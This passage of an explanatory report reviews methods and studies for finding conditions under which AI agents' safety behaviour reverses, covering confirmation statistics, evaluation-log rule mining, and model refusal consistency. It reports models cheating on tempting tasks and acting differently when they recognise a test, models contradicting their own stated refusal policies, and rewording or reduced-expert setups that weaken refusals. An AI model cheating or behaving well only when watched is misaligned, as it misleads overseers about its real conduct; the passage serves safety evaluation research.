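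After a fix, the team should also test tasks similar to those that triggered the exception. Training might teach the agent to be careful when it reads the word "deadline" but not when an impatient manager is waiting. The team can vary the deadline's length, replace it with other kinds of pressure, and replace the tool error with a missing permission. Some of these tasks should be new to the people who made the fix. If the agent behaves safely on all 20 tasks, its true unsafe rate could still be as high as 14%.

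An exception that misses its pass mark is unconfirmed, but it may still be real. Three unsafe tasks out of 20 give an interval of 3% to 38% for the true unsafe rate. The team can record the result and move on, or run a larger second test if the possible harm is serious. It should decide the size of that test in advance, because adding tasks one at a time until the fourth unsafe result would eventually confirm any exception. At a true rate of 3%, this would take 133 tasks on average.

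### New versions, and models that recognise a test

A confirmation applies only to the model version that the team tested. In Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments, adding irrelevant material to a scenario made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's models misbehave less. Two versions of the same developer's model can also differ. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, but it shows why a developer should repeat the regression tests on each new version and search its log for exceptions that the old version didn't have. If the old version is no longer available,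 failing to reproduce an exception on the new one can't show that the original exception was spurious.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a confirmed exception may not occur in real use, and a failed confirmation may be falsely reassuring. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43% of transcripts, but criticises the company for saying little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

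A model's belief about a test's purpose may affect its behaviour more than knowing that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially. The direction of the change depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. The line that peralice added to the prompt named what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had such a large effect on Fable 5.2.

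An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort a two-by-two test, because adding a deadline and a tool error may make the task look more contrived. Järviniemi and colleagues found that changes such as adding a conflict of goals could roughly double the odds that Claude 4.5 models remarked on being tested. The team should count such remarks in each of the four versions. If they are much more common in the version with both conditions, the agent may be reacting to the artificial setting rather than to the pressure.

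Counting a model's remarks about being tested is an imperfect check. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model makes such remarks in safety evaluations and in ordinary use, but cautions that a model that says nothing may still have noticed the test. Making the tasks more realistic helps more. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of test awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use, while the rate in tests that simulated real use was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate. For A, the team could start from real requests users made under a deadline, remove any private details, and have a tool fail partway through in a way it has failed before.

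## What rule searches on AI evaluation data have found

No published study appears to have used Suzuki's three-part definition to search an AI system's safety logs. The closest studies search safety labels for groups of prompts with high failure rates, mine association rules from security flaws, check models against their own stated policies, or measure how two risky conditions combine. Each result can be judged by whether it is a true reversal or only a higher failure rate, how many runs it rests on, whether the analysis accounted for the number of rules searched, and whether anyone confirmed it on new data.

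The closest method for agent logs is *AutoSpec* (2026), which improves the rules that a monitoring program uses to flag unsafe runs. It replays labelled runs through the rules, then broadens rules that miss unsafe runs and tightens rules that raise false alarms. The exceptions it finds are therefore runs that the monitor gets wrong, not reversals in the agent's behaviour.

### Divisi

Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) ran the search of safety data most like the one in this report. Their tool, *Divisi*, finds groups of rows with unusual outcomes and lets an analyst edit and re-rank them. They demonstrated it on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 38,000 prompts that language models wrote to fit a list of harm categories. Each row has a prompt, two answers, and a safety label for each answer.

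The prompts were turned into columns by clustering the words by meaning and keeping 5,000 clusters. Each column records whether a prompt contains any word from one cluster, such as one containing "phishing", "ddos" and "botnet". Searching the 75,000 rows took about six seconds.

With 5,000 columns there are 12.5 million possible pairs and 20.8 billion triples, so Divisi examines only a small fraction of them. It draws a random sample of rows (200 in this case) and considers only rules that at least one sampled row satisfies. For each sampled row, it scores each of the row's conditions on its own, keeps the best ones (50 by default), and tries adding each of the row's other conditions to them, building rules of up to three conditions by default.

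Sampling can miss small groups. A sample of 200 rows has an 87% chance of including a row from a group that makes up 1% of the data, but only a 55% chance for a group the size of exception A (0.4%). Sampling only unsafe rows improves the odds. Exception A accounts for 11% of the unsafe runs, so even 100 such rows would almost certainly include one from A. Divisi would still discard A, however, unless the analyst lowered its minimum group size from 1% of the data.

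One of the top groups combined a cluster of words about enforcement personnel with the cluster "law, laws". Both answers were unsafe for 84% of these prompts, many of which asked how to evade the authorities. When Sivaraman and colleagues removed each cluster in turn, the rate was 80% with the enforcement words alone and 52% with the law words alone.

This is far from a reversal, because the enforcement words predict unsafe answers almost as well without the law words. Suzuki's ceiling on the reference rule would remove it. Divisi measures this with its interaction effect, which divides a group's rate by the highest rate of any simpler group. Here it is 0.84 / 0.80, or 1.05, compared with 17 for exception A. The law words add only four percentage points, which could easily be chance in a search this large. In a group of 750 independent rows (1% of the data), an increase from 80% to 84% has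 a p-value of about 0.003, while the Bonferroni threshold for 12.5 million pairs is 4 in a billion.

Sivaraman and colleagues also looked for prompts with one safe answer and one unsafe answer. On average, 15.9% of prompts were split this way, compared with 29% of prompts that asked for addresses and over 38% of those that also contained "try" or "trying". Both increases are sizeable, but even in the smallest group, most prompts got two answers with the same label. The analysts found the smallest group by looking at a map of the prompts and checking which rules overlapped in one corner, so the number of alternatives they considered is unknown.

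Divisi provides some protection against chance findings by splitting the data in two. It uses one part for the initial search and calculates the figures on screen from the other, which works like a holdout test for the first list of groups. But every later edit and re-ranking uses the second part, so the analyst gradually searches the data meant for checking. The dataset also has about two rows per prompt, so a split by row could put the same prompt in both parts.

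Sivaraman and colleagues present Divisi as a tool for exploration rather than hypothesis testing, and warn that looking at too many groups produces false positives. In their trial, 13 data scientists used Divisi on an airline survey. Five wondered whether the patterns they saw were due to chance or spurious correlations, which the tool could not tell them. A safety team could use Divisi to get ideas quickly, but would need new prompts to test them.

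### Flaws that occur together in code

Peng, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code*, used a standard association-rule program on AI output. They had five open models write code for 148 prompts, five times each, which gave 3,700 snippets. A language model checked each snippet for nine kinds of security flaw and found at least one in 2,545 of them (68.8%). The rule search covered these flawed snippets, with a minimum support of 1% and a minimum confidence of 10%.

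The search found 44 rules. The rule with the highest lift (3.23) is that code with weak cryptography and a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser, also has hard-coded credentials, such as a password written into the program. Its confidence is 82.5%, which the published figures imply is 33 of 40 snippets, almost exactly the size of exception A.

The lift is misleading, though. It compares 82.5% with the 25.6% of all flawed snippets that have hard-coded credentials, but most of those snippets don't handle credentials. Among the 823 snippets to which the check applied, 79.1% had hard-coded credentials. Even if every applicable snippet among the 40 had them, the lift over comparable code would be at most 1.26. The rule may mostly reflect that programs with cryptography often handle passwords.

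The 40 snippets are also not independent. Each prompt produced 25 snippets, so all 40 could come from two prompts. Snippets from the same prompt tend to be alike, since for 65.5% of the prompts all five models agreed on whether the code had a flaw. One rule for DeepSeek-Coder alone has a confidence of 100%, but at a minimum support of 1% it could be based on as few as six snippets, which is the same problem as with exception C.

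Each of the 44 rules uses some flaws to predict another, so none is a reversal. Fifteen have a lift of 1 or less, which means their conditions don't make the predicted flaw more common. Peng and colleagues report no correction for the number of rules searched and no test on new code. They checked the judge on only 36 snippets.

The rules can still help code reviewers. Of the snippets with weak cryptography, 57% also have hard-coded credentials, so a reviewer who finds one flaw has good reason to look for the other, whatever the cause of the overlap. But a developer cannot set "weak cryptography" in advance as a condition for a new test, because those conditions have to come from the prompt.

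Peng and colleagues looked at the prompts separately. Words about databases appeared in 25 of the 51 riskiest prompts (49.0%) but only one of the 29 safest (3.4%). They also conclude that asking for secure code makes no difference, but they have very little evidence for this, because only one of those 80 prompts contained a word such as "secure" or "sanitize".

### Models that break their own stated rules

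The beliefs that guide a directed search usually come from people, but Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, took them from the models. Mittal asked four models about their policies on 45 categories of harmful request, including when they would refuse and whether a fictional setting would change their answer. Mittal also sorted each policy by type, such as absolute refusal or refusal with stated exceptions.

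Mittal then tested the same models in new conversations. The main test had 450 harmful prompts, ten per category, and 9,000 rewordings of them. The consistency score is the average share of answers that matched the stated policy.

| Model | Categories with a claim of absolute refusal | Consistency score | Original prompts refused | Reworded prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
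| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 of 45 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |

The score for o4-mini leaves out 13 categories for which it gave no usable policy.

The clearest contradiction involves DeepSeek-V3.1, which stated that it always refuses requests for religious proselytizing and then complied with all ten, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. This is unlikely to be due to chance. If the model complied with 34% of prompts in every category, the probability of complying with all ten would be about 21 in a million, or 0.004 after multiplying by the 180 combinations of model and category.

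But here the model's claim is wrong, much like the belief that retired people use coupons. Most people would see little harm in a post promoting Hinduism, so a developer might reasonably correct the stated policy and leave the behaviour alone. A search guided by a model's claims about itself will find many such cases, because those claims may be stricter than its developer intended.

The rewordings look more like a reversal, because three of the models refused most of the original prompts but complied with most of the reworded ones. However, the rule is weak, since these models refused only 56% to 67% of the original prompts, and the supposed exception covers twenty times as many prompts as the rule.

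The labelling may also make the change look larger than it was. The audit counted a substantial answer as compliance if it contained none of 48 refusal phrases. Some rewordings were in other languages, including Chinese, so if the list has only English phrases, a long refusal in Chinese would count as compliance. The same kind of error produced the false exception for a badly read language.

DeepSeek-V3.1 sorted the policies and judged the unclear answers. Mittal calls it external to the four models, but it is one of them. GPT-4o agreed with it in 86.7% of cases when sorting the policies again, so this overlap probably matters less than the refusal phrases.

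### Tools for finding failing groups

Machine learning engineers already have tools for finding groups with high error rates. Slice Finder (2020) tries combinations of conditions in the way described earlier, while DivExplorer (2021) first finds all the common combinations and then ranks them. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that both compare each group with the whole dataset, so they look for raised error rates whether or not the group contradicts a reliable rule.

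Divisi's example with census data shows what this kind of search usually produces. A model that predicted whether people earn at least $50,000 a year was wrong 11.6% of the time. The first group on the list, married people with no capital gains or losses, had an error rate of 25.3% and covered 38% of the data. Finding this group is useful to someone who wants to improve the model's average accuracy, but the model's predictions were still correct for about three-quarters of the people in it.

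Some of these tools account for multiple testing with α-investing, which starts with an allowance for error, subtracts from it for each test, and adds some back for each discovery. Speed is a bigger obstacle for exception mining. When Sivaraman and colleagues ran searches modelled on Slice Finder and DivExplorer, both became much slower as the minimum group size fell, and the DivExplorer-style search ran out of memory on a table with 2,000 columns.

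Facebook has used association rules on its data centre logs. Lin, Muzumdar and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Dimensional Analysis for Root Cause Investigation in a Large-Scale Service Environment*, count support only among failures, so that they don't miss a rare fault because normal records vastly outnumber it. By that measure, exception A has support of 11% instead of 0.4%, and would easily pass a 1% floor.

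They rank the results by lift, and explain why with an example of 100 failures and a million normal records. If a feature appears in every failure and in 1% of the normal records, its confidence is just under 1%, but its lift is about 99. Such a feature is an excellent clue for an engineer looking for a cause, but it is far from a reversal, since over 99% of the records with it are normal.

Other tools, like the document-removal program of Rorseth and colleagues, create new tests instead of searching old ones. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that alternates between asking questions on new topics and making small changes to questions it has already tried. It spends more effort where it finds more failures, then clusters the failures by topic and type of error. A language model describes each cluster from a few typical failures and some from the cluster's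 edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right.

These pairs are valuable because they show where the failure stops. But the clusters contain only failures, so they don't show how often the model fails on such questions. The overall error rates don't show this either, because the program deliberately steered towards the model's mistakes. Grok-4.1-fast, for example, was wrong on 47% of the questions that started from the MMLU exam benchmark. To get a real rate, someone would have to write new questions from the cluster's description. ProbeLLM also covers only questions with checkable answers, not safety.

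### Whether the groups are real, and whether they help people

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, checked whether such tools find groups that really exist. They used questions that already had topic labels, so they could calculate which topics a model failed on and see whether the tools found the same ones. A model failed on a topic if it got at least a third of the answers wrong.

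In a set of 4,900 school maths problems covering 49 skills, GPT-4o had one such topic, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which accounted for 37.6%. Meeting this threshold again indicates a raised error rate but not necessarily a reversal, which requires more wrong answers than right ones.

Stringham and colleagues left out one skill with 0% accuracy because it would have skewed their results. That was sensible for their purpose, but in a search for exceptions it would be the first group to read. The 0% might reflect a real blind spot, or the answer key might be wrong, as it was for some of the airline tasks.

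The tools had mixed success. One of the best methods was also the simplest: giving GPT-4o all the failures and asking what they had in common. A method that also showed it the successes had lower recall of the known topics in six of seven comparisons. The successes may still be useful, because recall doesn't penalise false descriptions, and a model that sees only failures can easily name something that is just as common among the successes.

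An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues (2023) taught people a language model's failure patterns, but this did not improve their accuracy on exam questions they answered with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was a poor measure, because someone may correctly distrust the model's answer and still not know the right one. When they asked people to predict whether the model would fail, the teaching helped. Predicting failure is the more relevant skill for a safety team, which needs to know when to keep an agent away from a task.

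### Experiments that combine two conditions

There seems to be no published evaluation that reports counts for a case like exception A, where two conditions are each harmless alone but together reverse the agent's behaviour. The closest is the test of missing restrictions by Ying and colleagues, described in the previous section. Its result held up on new kinds of task.

Some language models contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. Companies can save computing power by using even fewer. In another experiment with two conditions, *SafeStart* (2026) compares a model's rate of unsafe answers when it uses its usual eight experts and when it uses only two. The published percentages imply the following counts of unsafe answers.

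| | Eight experts | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6 of 472 (1.3%) | 149 of 472 (31.6%) |
| Prompt worded to weaken refusals | 26 of 472 (5.5%) | 251 of 472 (53.2%) |

When both conditions held, 53% of answers were unsafe, but using only two experts was already dangerous by itself. The interaction is 17 percentage points, but the two conditions do not reinforce each other on the odds scale. The wording alone multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by about 4.5, and using only two experts multiplies them by about 36. Together, these would predict an unsafe rate of 68%, which is higher than the actual rate.

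The same experiment shows how a badly chosen column can hide a reversal. With the refusal-weakening wording, cutting the experts from eight to six or four lowered the unsafe rate from 5.5% to about 2%. If a log recorded only whether the number of experts was below normal, it would group these runs with the dangerous ones. The unsafe rate for the whole group would be 19%, and a search would miss the reversal.

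Changing a single condition can also change a rate substantially. *Workerville* (2026) studies agents in simulated organisations. When one condition in the "vertical" category changed, the rate of one measured outcome rose from 4.3% to 51.1% over 1,026 paired tasks. The comparison was planned and used Holm's correction, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise, but 51.1% is too close to half to show that the outcome had come to occur in most cases. In five of the six models, combining three adverse conditions gave lower rates than combining two.

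*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar overlap. Four hazards tested one at a time reduced agents' task success by a total of 67.3 percentage points, but together they reduced it by only 38.2. Some overlap is inevitable because an agent can fail a task only once. But the combined test produced failures that none of the hazards caused alone, which a comparison of totals would miss. The paper also recommends recording whether the agent actually met each hazard. In a safety log, an agent that never reaches a faulty tool counts as safe, which makes the combination of hazards look less dangerous than it is.

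### Requests that are harmful only in combination

Sometimes the reversal is in the request rather than the model's behaviour. Each of the 400 test prompts in *MSTS* (2025) combines a text and an image that reveal their full unsafe meaning only together. Similarly, *SEAM* (2026) has 150 rules for agents that operate a computer. Each rule depends on facts from different screens, so no single screen shows that the action would be harmful.

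Suppose a model complies with every request. Its responses are safe when only the text or only the image is suspicious, and unsafe when the two together make the request harmful. A search would report this as an exception rule, even though the model did the same thing every time. The developer would need to teach the model to recognise the harm rather than look for a trigger that changes its behaviour.

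*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tests whether models contain the information needed to judge a scene and a request together. Each group of test cases combines a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to observe and a request to act. Only acting in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule that uses the image or the text alone can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups, while a detector trained on a model's internal signals ranked it first in 95.8% of them. The model therefore contained the information, but the test doesn't show whether that information would have affected its behaviour.

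### Small pilots and a log worth searching

Even a large gap between groups can fall well short of a reversal. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of reworded harmful prompts overall. Rewording overturned more than 20% of refusals for written material such as ransomware notes, and none for executable malware. The overall rate doesn't show this difference, but the models still refused most requests of both kinds.

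*Alignment Backfire* (2026) drew four hypotheses from very small groups, and its main experiment confirmed none of them. The hypotheses came from a pilot in Japanese that tested 11 mixtures of aligned and ordinary models, with two runs of each. The main experiment instead found that alignment had opposite effects in Japanese and English, which nobody had predicted. This experiment was also exploratory, so that result needed testing on new data too.

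At least one public dataset would suit an exception search. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tested 12 agents in 1,072 scenarios, once with instructions that gave the agent freedom to work independently and once with a safety warning. The 25,728 runs cover 16 kinds of risk, with 67 scenarios for each. Jia and colleagues compare average unsafe rates across agents, instructions and kinds of risk, but they don't search for exceptions to a rule.

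The average unsafe rate was 47.1%, so a search would have to start with the safest agents or the least risky scenarios to find any strong rules. There are 384 combinations of agent, kind of risk and instructions, each with 67 runs. The Bonferroni threshold would be 130 in a million, compared with 1.7 in a million for the invented log. The main difficulty is that experts wrote only seven scenarios for each kind of risk and a language model based the other 60 on those seven, so an analyst would have to allow for how much the scenarios resemble each other.
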